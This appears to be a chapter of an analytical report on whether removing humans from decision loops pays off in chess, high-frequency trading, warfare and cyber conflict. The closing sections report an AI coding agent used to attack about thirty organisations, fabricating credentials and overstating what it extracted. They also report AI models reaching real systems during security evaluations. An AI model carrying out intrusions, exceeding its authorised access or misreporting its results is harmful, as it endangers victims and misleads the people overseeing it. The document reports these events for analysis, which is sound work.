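
### Chess and the performance ceiling

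Correspondence chess, in which a game can last more than a year, lets players use chess programs freely, so opponents have much the same AI. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls a period when a hard-working person with a program could beat one who relied on programs alone. In 2017 he defeated the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a surprising twelfth move. The move appears to lose a piece in a quick computer search, and only a deeper search reveals its strength. Edwards says the idea came from a human and was confirmed by computer.

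By Branwen's account, human partners stopped being useful in advanced chess about ten years before Edwards won that game. Players with months to research an opening may have stayed useful for longer than players at the board. But Edwards chose the examples from his own wins, so they cannot show how often a human idea decided a game.

The period ended when chess programs adopted neural networks. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Draws were already common in the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*, whose winner won three games and drew thirteen. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, and every one was a draw.

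Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote that a game played properly by both sides ought to be a draw. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes him and notes that 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

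Chess seems to have a *performance ceiling*, a level beyond which better decisions no longer improve the result. Once both sides are close to it, a player will draw whether they check each of the program's moves or leave every move to it, and a slightly better program would not change that. Organisers can respond by changing the game. In the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws*, one participant describes an experimental tournament with imposed openings, since otherwise every game would end in a draw.

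Some office work also leaves little room for better decisions. The court assistant was already right 98% of the time about whether a file contained a proper sworn declaration, so even a perfect decider could improve accuracy by only two percentage points. Better judgement can help more in tasks where nobody is close to perfect, such as forecasting a war or choosing a research project.

### What a better decision is worth

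In ChatBench, GPT-4o alone got 88.4% of answers right, and the assisted workers got 85.1%. As with speed, the value of this lead depends on how the contest rewards it. If each right answer earns a dollar, the AI alone earns about 4% more. If a job needs ten right answers in a row, the AI alone completes 29% of jobs and the assisted workers complete 20%, provided that mistakes are independent. If the whole prize goes to the side with more right answers, the AI alone would win about 58% of the time over ten questions, counting a tie as half a win, and more than 98% of the time over 1,000 questions, because luck mostly evens out.

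These sums treat all mistakes as equally costly, but average accuracy does not reveal how often a mistake will do lasting damage.

A lead in quality also lasts only as long as rivals keep their bad habits. Workers who trusted GPT-4o as much as the simulated rule did would reach 87.7% while still making the final decision. In the contest over 1,000 questions, the AI alone would then beat them only about 69% of the time.

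## What did financial markets show when trading became too fast for people?

High-frequency trading is the clearest case of taking people out of the loop. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Today the fastest firms measure their reactions in microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a light, and by then the trade is over.

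People still write the trading programs and choose which markets to enter, so they have given up only the decision to place each order. A firm that made a trader approve every order would lose every contest of speed, but a team of people and programs could still win some by setting its rules in advance.

### How an old price starts a race

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, and handles incoming messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to buy a share at £10.00 and to sell it at £10.02. The firm hopes to earn the difference, the *bid-ask spread*, from investors. Then a related price jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.10.

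For a moment, the offer to sell at £10.02 still stands. The firm sends a message to cancel it, while its rivals send orders to buy, because whoever gets the share gains 8p. If the cancellation arrives first, the firm avoids the loss. Otherwise the fastest rival gains the 8p and the others get nothing.

Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. All the firms have the same information, and the right decision is obvious, so only speed separates them. The economist Eric Budish, in his talk *Viewpoint* (2023), explains that the firm with the old offer usually loses even if all the firms are equally fast. With six firms, one is trying to cancel and five are trying to buy, so a buyer is first five times in six. Firms that post offers expect these losses and widen their spreads to cover them, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

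### What the failed orders revealed

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they don't show which firms lost a race to trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete record of messages, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research. It covered the large companies in the FTSE 350 index. The researchers counted a race when at least two firms went after the same offer at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

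The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel two or three kilometres. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had arrived slightly earlier, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses in the races. They did 80% of the taking but had posted only 42% of the available offers, so much of the money came from slower firms. The slower firms tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races that involved their offers. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm noticed its price was out of date, it had already heard that its offer had been taken.

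The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly one in five lost money. But races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and their profits came to £42 for every £1 million traded. At that rate, races in stock markets worldwide would make about $5 billion a year in profits.

The rate depends on what counts as "almost the same time". It falls to £20 per million with a limit of 50 microseconds and rises to £74 with a limit of 3,000 microseconds. Scaled in proportion, the worldwide prize would be about $2.4 billion to $8.8 billion. The data are also eleven years old. Orders still reach the Chicago futures exchange CME within microseconds of one another, and *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) presents races as the leading explanation, but the public data cannot confirm this because they omit failed orders.

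### A small share of a very large market

The world's listed companies are worth well over $100 trillion, so the racers' $5 billion a year is less than 0.005% of that. If shares return a modest 5% a year, their owners gain more than $5 trillion, about a thousand times as much as the racers, without making any fast decisions. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays the racers about 42p, which hardly matters if they keep the shares for ten years.

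Budish puts the race's total across shares, currencies, bonds and other assets in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Even $50 billion would be only about 1% of what shareholders gain under the same assumption.

Other ways of profiting from old prices have been worth much less. Borrill (2026), in *Engineered Simultaneity*, cites an American estimate that traders gained $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trades, or about $4 per million dollars traded, by seeing prices before they appeared on the slower official feed. Borrill also cites a study of private trading venues in Britain, where high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades at out-of-date prices. Even that success rate would earn a firm little if the gain on each trade were small.

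A firm that won every race also could not make the total profit much bigger by reinvesting its winnings, because that profit depends on other people's trading. In London, total trading volume explained 81% of the daily variation in race profits. The firm would not own much of the economy either, since racers typically sell what they buy straight away, while control of a company belongs to those who hold its shares and vote. Removing people therefore gives a complete advantage over anyone who insists on approving each order, but only in this kind of trading.

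### Faster trades for the same prize

The fastest firm also has to keep paying to stay ahead. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both follow the same index of 500 American companies. Their prices move together from minute to minute but not over a thousandth of a second. A program that detects a change in one price can therefore trade the other investment before its price catches up.

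*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that the median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The opportunities were just as profitable in 2011, but traders had to be about fourteen times as fast to take them.

This kind of speed was expensive and soon went out of date. In 2010, a company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it, but within a few years rivals were using faster microwave towers. In the model by Budish and colleagues, firms keep entering until their total spending on speed equals the profit available from being fast. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each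 firm has to invest or lose money to rivals that do, but none gets ahead when they all invest.

The move to electronic trading made trades much cheaper for investors, but most of that saving came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

On the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the profit per trade shrank as trading got faster. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) looked for traders who exchange one currency for another through a third. For example, one bitcoin might buy 30 ether directly, or it might buy 582,012 dogecoin, which then buy slightly more than 30 ether. The indirect exchange is profitable only if both trades go through before the prices change.

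Nemmi and colleagues found 402 million probable detours between 2017 and May 2023. In one of the two main types, the typical gap between the first and second trade fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10, and the median price difference that traders exploited also shrank. After fees, traders earned an average of 4 to 15 cents per detour, depending on the type, and $31.2 million in total over almost six years. These figures are estimates. Binance's public data do not identify traders, so the researchers had to infer which trades belonged together and what fees the traders paid, and they could not count failed attempts.

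The two markets differ because the American opportunities come from news, which keeps arriving no matter how fast traders become, while on Binance the price differences shrank. Greater speed did not make the typical trade more profitable in either market.

### When faster decisions are worse

The decisions in a London race are so simple that firms build them into specialised hardware. Harder decisions take more computing, and a program that rushes them may lose more through mistakes than it gains through speed. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models in a simulated stock market. All the models saw the same prices, but those that answered sooner could trade on better terms. The researchers sped up the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, which also made the models less accurate.

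| Model | Time to decide | Gain or loss in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1,302 milliseconds | +17.2% |
| Larger | 801 milliseconds | +23.1% |
| Larger | 713 milliseconds | +26.5% |
| Larger | 623 milliseconds | +12.9% |
| Larger | 558 milliseconds | 0% |
| Smaller | 619 milliseconds | −3.3% |
| Smaller | 394 milliseconds | −12.9% |
| Smaller | 386 milliseconds | −7.3% |

The larger model earned most at 713 milliseconds. Making it another 90 milliseconds faster halved its gain, and at 558 milliseconds it was too degraded to earn anything. The smaller model lost money at all three speeds, and its two faster versions lost more. In this market, a firm would have done better to buy a more capable model than to make a weak one faster.

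The simulation used two companies' shares on a single day in 2024, which is too little evidence to expect a return of 26.5% a day. The models were also small, and better ones may combine speed with good judgement. But in London, the winner of a race to trade often beats the loser by only 10 microseconds. Even the fastest model in the table took almost 40,000 times that long to decide, so a firm that used such a model in its races would lose them all.

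Kang and colleagues also had models play the fighting game *Street Fighter*, and a model of intermediate speed again played best. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so models gained nothing by deciding in less than 200 milliseconds.

Fast programs can also make a bad situation worse before anyone can step in. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency traders amplified the fall but did not start it. The average profit per race would not show a loss of that kind.

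### Rules that remove the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose to end the race with *batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them all at a single price, instead of handling them one by one. In the earlier example, the firm would usually have time to cancel its offer at £10.02. If it didn't cancel in time, its rivals would all reach the same auction and have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards £10.10. The gain would then go to the firm with the old offer instead of the fastest buyer.

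Being faster would still help when news arrives just before an auction closes. If the fast firms are 3 milliseconds ahead and auctions are 100 milliseconds apart, this applies to about 3% of news, and even then the fast firms must compete with one another on price. In the contest function, the rule lowers the exponent r, so a slight lead no longer wins most of the prize. The rule would not bring people back into the loop, because nobody can approve an order in a tenth of a second.

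Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for years, holding them every five seconds by 2014. It switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, according to The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's magazine. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that losses to better-informed or faster traders rose substantially, though other trading costs fell. More shares changed hands, probably because of latency arbitrage.

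Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) is more favourable to the switch. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports narrower spreads and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a high-speed trading firm, so it has an interest in the answer. A third study, which Aldridge summarises, found that trading in small and medium-sized companies improved, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

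The pandemic began to disrupt markets just as Taiwan changed its rules, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Taiwan also held its auctions every five seconds, while Budish and colleagues suggest holding them every tenth of a second. No new price can form between auctions, so the longer wait delays the market's response to news much more. The evidence that batching holds back fast traders is stronger than the evidence that it makes markets better for everyone.

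Several European venues hold batch auctions alongside continuous trading. Aldridge reports that the European Union's markets regulator found 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. Such auctions can protect some orders from competition on speed, but they still depend on the continuous market for prices.

Another remedy is a *speed bump*, a short delay that an exchange imposes on incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays all of them by 350 microseconds, at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London. This gives IEX time to update orders tied to the market price before a faster trader can exploit the old price. But because the delay is the same for everyone, a firm that has posted an offer at a fixed price must still race to cancel it.

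Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage in London would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors, or between 7% and 42% depending on how one defines a race. Exchanges have little reason to end it, because those in America earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. Budish argues that the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would attract customers, but its rivals could copy the rule and compete away its profits. Each investor would save too little to campaign for the change, and a few trading firms have a great deal to lose. A regulator could still impose batch auctions on every exchange at once, and a firm with faster machines would have to follow the rule to keep trading there.

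## Does removing humans win battles, and does it win wars?

Some fights are over in seconds, and a side that waits for a person to approve each shot will lose them. Nobody can impose a rule to slow a battle down, as an exchange can slow trading by holding auctions. But wars last for months or years, and armies spend most of that time on work other than fighting, such as building missiles, moving fuel and locating the enemy.

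### Attacks that leave no time to ask

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first see a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile arrives 92 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and 31 seconds later at three times that speed. A ship's last-defence guns reach only about two kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in seven seconds and the faster one in two.

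An officer could probably approve a shot at one slow missile in time. If ten arrive together, the officer has about nine seconds to decide on each, or three if they are fast, and must also check that none is a friendly aircraft. Many warships therefore carry weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic.

Few navies would require a captain to approve every shot, and doing so might well lose the ship. Supervised defences, which can fire without approval for each shot, were already common by 2015, so the advantage spread long ago. Their crews choose when to switch the weapon on and can stop it if a friendly aircraft comes near. An autonomy defector that removed this supervision would save only the time it takes to switch the weapon on, and would run a higher risk of shooting down its own aircraft during the long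 periods when nobody is attacking.

Ukraine's defence against Russian Shahed attack drones may also be moving towards interceptors that need no pilot. Some Shaheds now dodge, and software can correct an interceptor's course faster than a pilot who sees delayed video and cannot feel the wind. But Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that most Ukrainian interceptors still relied on a pilot.

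### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, the main reason to take the pilot out of a drone's last seconds of flight has been the unreliable radio link. Both armies use small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers near a target drown out the signal, hills block it, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late. An ordinary drone that loses contact with its pilot usually misses or crashes.

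With *last-mile guidance*, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the video still works, and software on the drone flies the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

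These figures come from interviews with several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Their accounts agreed, but that is weaker evidence than a count of launches and hits, and the companies have products to sell. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones. One manufacturer claims a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from a single brigade. A drone also counts as hitting its target if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without striking a vulnerable part.

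Skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time. At the midpoint of each range, guidance makes a typical drone five times as likely to hit, but an expert's only about twice as likely. An army that needed almost seven drones per hit would need between one and two with guidance. New pilots can also learn the system in a day or less, so an army short of experts gains the most.

The technique spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. Since spring 2026, the longer-range drones have attacked supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

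A person still usually picks the target, so the gain comes from people working with software. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The drones Ukraine uses to attack deep inside Russia spend hours over cities, and their operators have no plans to let them choose targets.

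Russia has probably gone further. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2U drones found a computer able to run AI software but no parts that would let an operator control them. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that the V2U has likely selected targets by itself in combat, and that Russia continues to use it despite civilian casualties. Such a drone can search for targets where no video signal reaches. This gives it a real advantage over a drone whose pilot must first see the target, but only in those places and only if it recognises targets correctly.

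### What a faster plan is worth

The United States Air Force has measured how quickly software can plan an attack. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), officers and AI tools drew up *courses of action*, plans that specify, for example, which aircraft should strike which targets with which weapons.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people in the second experiment produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

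The machines did better in the third experiment. According to the official results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to plan, and 48% of their plans were viable. AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable.

The Air Force had deliberately made the problems hard for the human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that they faced unfamiliar problems under time pressure, with about 20 pages of new material to remember. One planner had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best system had rewritten the briefing material so that its software could read it easily. Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps the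 Air Force lists for producing a plan it can carry out.

These results compare AI with people working without it. In an augmented team, the AI would write the plan and an officer would check it. The table shows how this would affect a 25-minute engagement and a four-hour strike cycle, assuming that the AI takes one minute to write the plan, the officer takes two minutes to check it, and people working alone need 19 minutes for the plan in both cases.

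| Who plans | Short engagement | Strike cycle |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 minutes | 240 minutes |
| AI, with an officer checking | 9 minutes | 224 minutes |
| AI alone | 7 minutes | 222 minutes |

Saving 18 minutes makes the short engagement about 3.6 times as fast but the strike cycle only 8% faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. Most of this gain comes from the AI. Compared with the augmented team, removing the officer as well makes the short engagement 1.3 times as fast and the strike cycle less than 1% faster.

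The officer may even save time. If 3% of the AI's plans fail and each unchecked failure means starting again, the AI alone needs an average of 7.2 minutes for the short engagement and 229 minutes for the strike cycle. Compared with an AI whose officer catches every failure, it is still faster in the short engagement but now about five minutes slower in the strike cycle. A failed strike may also lead to the loss of aircraft and lives.

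In a later experiment, in May 2026, battle managers used several AI tools at once but still made the decisions themselves. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team used to take 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one participant's impression, but it suggests that a military can work much faster without taking humans out of the loop.

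### What a campaign waits for

A force with 1,000 missiles that fires 100 a day runs out in ten days. If faster targeting doubles its rate of fire, it runs out in five and must wait for more to be made. In 2024 Ukraine ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, which CSIS says could make only 120 a year. Faster battlefield decisions would not have sped up delivery, although better ones might have made each drone more useful.

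Long-range strikes also need a lot of preparation. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, may fly more than 1,250 kilometres along a route with over 1,000 waypoints. Its operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that draws on satellite images and radar data about air defences. AI can help write the plan, but someone still has to collect the images, and the drone still has to fly the route.

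Holding ground is even harder to automate. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of remote-controlled ground robots and drones and no infantry. The machines destroyed the positions, and the surviving machines then went back behind Ukrainian lines. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites General Matthew Ridgway's 1950s warning that air and naval power can leave a void on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers can fill.

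The attacks on Russian convoys are the best evidence that a tactical improvement can decide a campaign. An army without fuel or shells cannot hold its front for long, and Axe thinks the longer-range drones may be decisive. If he is right, it will be because they destroy supplies faster than Russia can replace them. The number of drones and the share that get through would matter more than how quickly each lorry is chosen, and Ukraine can increase both while a person picks the targets.

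### Is human judgement a strength or a bottleneck?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that better AI makes people more important to an army. They divide a decision into four parts: collecting data, predicting what the data don't show, judging what matters, and acting. Software might predict that a lorry has a 90% chance of carrying ammunition. Whether that is enough to justify firing on it beside a hospital depends on how much the army values destroying the ammunition compared with protecting the patients. AI makes predictions easier to produce, so armies will make many more of them, and each one needs human judgement.

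Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rules written in advance to be enough in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and the goals are clear. An automatic weapon may fire at the wrong people when the goals are clear but the data are poor. People and machines should work together when the data are good but the goals are hard to specify, as in much intelligence work. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and clear goals, so Goldfarb and Lindsay leave them to people.

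Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that a clever enemy will change the problem. If software recognises tanks, the enemy can hide its weapons in buses, feed the software false data, or provoke a scandal that splits the alliance using it. They therefore expect wars fought with AI to bring uncertainty and persistent controversy.

They were writing about software that predicts, but AI now drafts whole plans from a commander's written intentions and probably does some of the work they reserved for people. Their main point does not depend on what machines can do, because a machine that chose a country's war aims would still need a standard for choosing them, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

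Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, take nearly the opposite view, though they do not name Goldfarb and Lindsay. They compare the officer in the loop to a television comedy heroine who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides the unwrapped ones in her hat, and her supervisor, seeing none left over, orders it to go faster. They predict that officers who cannot keep up will approve decisions in bundles, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. They expect the army to keep claiming that a human is in the loop even though the machine is making the decisions. War Room, the college's online journal, later ran a podcast with them under the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we’re going to lose."

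Hill and Gerras's main evidence is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. Hill and Gerras take this as a sign of what happens at machine speed. But 50 targets at 20 seconds each take only 17 minutes. The officer could have spent five minutes on each and finished in just over four hours. The reviews were so brief because the system kept supplying targets and the army accepted a quick look. Removing the reviewer would save such an army 17 minutes a day, while giving the reviewer more time might lead it to strike fewer of the wrong people.

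Hill and Gerras are more convincing about missile defence and battles between large numbers of drones, where the enemy sets the pace, while Goldfarb and Lindsay are more convincing about the purpose of a war. Their real disagreement is over choosing targets, where officers feel hurried and the data are often poor. Opinion is divided even at the War College. War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, by two other faculty members, concludes from wargames that machines can rush commanders into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

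### More targets than anyone had checked

In the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the system helped American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds.

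If 1% of the entries in a target list are out of date, an army will hit one wrong place a day at 100 strikes a day and ten at 1,000. To strike ten times as many targets without making more mistakes, it must cut the share of outdated entries to 0.1%. An analyst at a British defence institute said in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

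On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, the American military thought it was hitting a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. GZERO Media blames outdated intelligence and says people often blame AI for such disasters without evidence that anyone used it.

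In September, American media reported the findings of Pentagon investigators. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, says the military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

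The dispute is partly over who should have noticed the age of the data. Palantir's answer and the investigators' finding can both be true, because officers may assume that a company's software checks the age of its data when it does not. It is also unclear how much the officers decided. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) points out that the public still does not know which decisions the military has automated.

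An AI deciding alone from the same database would have used the same wrong entry. An AI that searched both systems might have found the 2019 note, but an augmented team could have run the same search. Removing the officers would have sped up a stage that was already too fast for the intelligence it relied on.

### Why victories may not settle a war

Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that war is a form of bargaining. Suppose that two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and that fighting would cost each of them 10. If the first country has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 60 minus 10, or 50, from a war, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 50. The second can expect 40 minus 10, or 30, so it will give up as much as 70 to avoid fighting. Both countries therefore prefer a deal that gives the first between 50 and 70 to a war.

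Now suppose that autonomous weapons raise the first country's chance of winning to 90%. It will no longer accept less than 80. If the second country knows about the weapons, it will concede, and the first will gain territory without a fight. But weapons that depend on speed and surprise often have to stay secret. If the second country doesn't know about them, it will still offer no more than 70, and the two will go to war even though both would have done better with a deal.

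Machines also make it harder for a government to show determination. Sending soldiers shows the enemy how much the government cares, because it accepts that some of them will die. If it sends only robots, it might be strong or it might be unwilling to suffer any losses. The enemy may test this by attacking civilians instead, and Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack carried out more terrorism.

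Lindsay points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had far better technology but did not win decisively. The war on Iran may be another case. Krugman's opinion piece *Donald Trump's Ego-Driven "Excursion" Has Crashed Into Reality* argues that America lost it, because Iran might still refuse to limit its nuclear programme or its control over the Strait of Hormuz. Others will judge the result differently, but the number of targets struck in a day does not show who won.

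### Weapons that do not need to be quick

Even a country that wins every battle has to fear a rival's nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate, called a *second-strike capability*, by hiding some of these weapons on submarines at sea and on lorries that move around on land.

To disarm such a rival, an attacker must destroy practically all of its launchers. Suppose the rival has 200 and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, at least one launcher survives 87% of the time, and one missile can be enough to destroy a city.

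Deciding faster would help against launchers that move. A launcher that changes position every 15 minutes would escape the 25-minute engagement in the earlier example, but not the seven-minute one, or the nine-minute one in which an officer checks the plan. The defector would therefore have an advantage only against launchers that move every eight minutes or so. With submarines, the difficulty is detecting a quiet object in a very large ocean, and deciding sooner to attack does not help a navy that cannot find the submarine.

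A country with nuclear weapons on hidden submarines does not have to respond quickly to an attack. It can retaliate a day later, so it can keep people in charge of those weapons even if its enemy does not. A country whose few missiles sit in known silos may have half an hour or less to launch them before they are destroyed, and might be tempted to leave the decision to a machine.

This protection could fail if a new sensor revealed every submarine at once or a cyberattack blocked the order to retaliate. The 200 chances would then no longer be independent. Either breakthrough would have to come from better technology, which an augmented team could also use.

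Nuclear weapons protect a country only against losses it would plausibly risk its own destruction to prevent. A faster opponent might still sink some of its ships or take a remote island. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has them lack this protection. An autonomous force might defeat their armies quickly, but the attacker would then have to govern the people who live there.

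## Does conflict between computer networks reward operations without people?

An attack on a computer network needs no missiles or fuel, and software can copy files or shut down a machine on another continent within seconds. Waiting for people could therefore take up a larger share of the time than it does in a physical war. But the attacker still has to find a way in, and the defenders have to repair thousands of machines that belong to different owners and are in use for other work.

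The table assumes that both sides already use good AI. Its entries are rough judgements, and a particular attack may not fit them.

| Stage | What usually limits it | What removing people adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: finding a flaw | Computing power and the difficulty of the problem | Little |
| Attack: getting in | Human numbers, if someone must approve each attempt | More attempts |
| Attack: spreading | Human speed, if the defenders react within minutes | Sometimes the difference between success and failure |
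| Attack: using the access | The value of what is inside, or the victim's response | Little |
| Defence: detection | Human numbers, if people must read every warning | More warnings checked |
| Defence: containment | Human speed | Minutes or hours, with a risk of shutting down healthy systems |
| Defence: writing a fix | A few experts, and testing | Some time |
| Defence: installing it everywhere | Many separate owners, and old machines | Days or weeks, where owners allow it |

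### Where an attacker waits for people

Finding a new flaw in a widely used program used to depend on rare experts. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, cites the researcher Sean Heelan's view that a capable state is now limited by how much AI computing it can buy rather than by how many skilled hackers it can recruit. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although the testers had planted no flaw in it. A team whose people choose which programs to search can use the same models, so it loses little time at this stage.

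The number of people available to give approvals matters more when an attacker tries to get into many organisations at once. If approvals took 50 minutes for each of 1,000 organisations, one person working eight hours a day would need 104 days. If the AI could search the whole list by itself, and the person dealt only with the 20 organisations where it found an opening, approvals would take about two days. Letting the AI search alone would therefore save about 102 days, and removing the person entirely would save only the remaining two.

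An attacker that breaks into a network usually has to move from the first machine to more important ones before the defenders shut it out. An attacker that waits half an hour for human approval will fail if the defenders react in ten minutes, but the wait makes no difference if they take three weeks to notice the intrusion.

How long the rest of the attack takes depends on the attacker's aim. A spy may want to stay unnoticed for months, and a blackmailer has to wait for the victim to pay. Sabotage can be quicker, since disabling one essential system may stop a whole organisation.

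### How much people still did in an AI-run spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. People were therefore out of the loop for most individual actions, but they still chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to take.

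The remaining 10–20% is a share of the work, not of the campaign's length. If a campaign lasted ten days and its six decisions took an hour each, removing them would shorten it by only 2.5%.

The AI also made mistakes. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, notes that Anthropic admitted the chatbot had made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were public. Software can detect a false password by trying it, but recognising that a stolen document is worthless is harder, and a spy agency that left that judgement to the same AI might act on the document.

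Later cases suggest that agents can get further without help. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic weaknesses such as exposed login details. In October, an attacker reportedly used Artex, a program that runs AI agents, to break into the European Commission. People still take part in such attacks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some recent break-ins set up further activity by either agents or people.

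### A competition in which both sides had the same models

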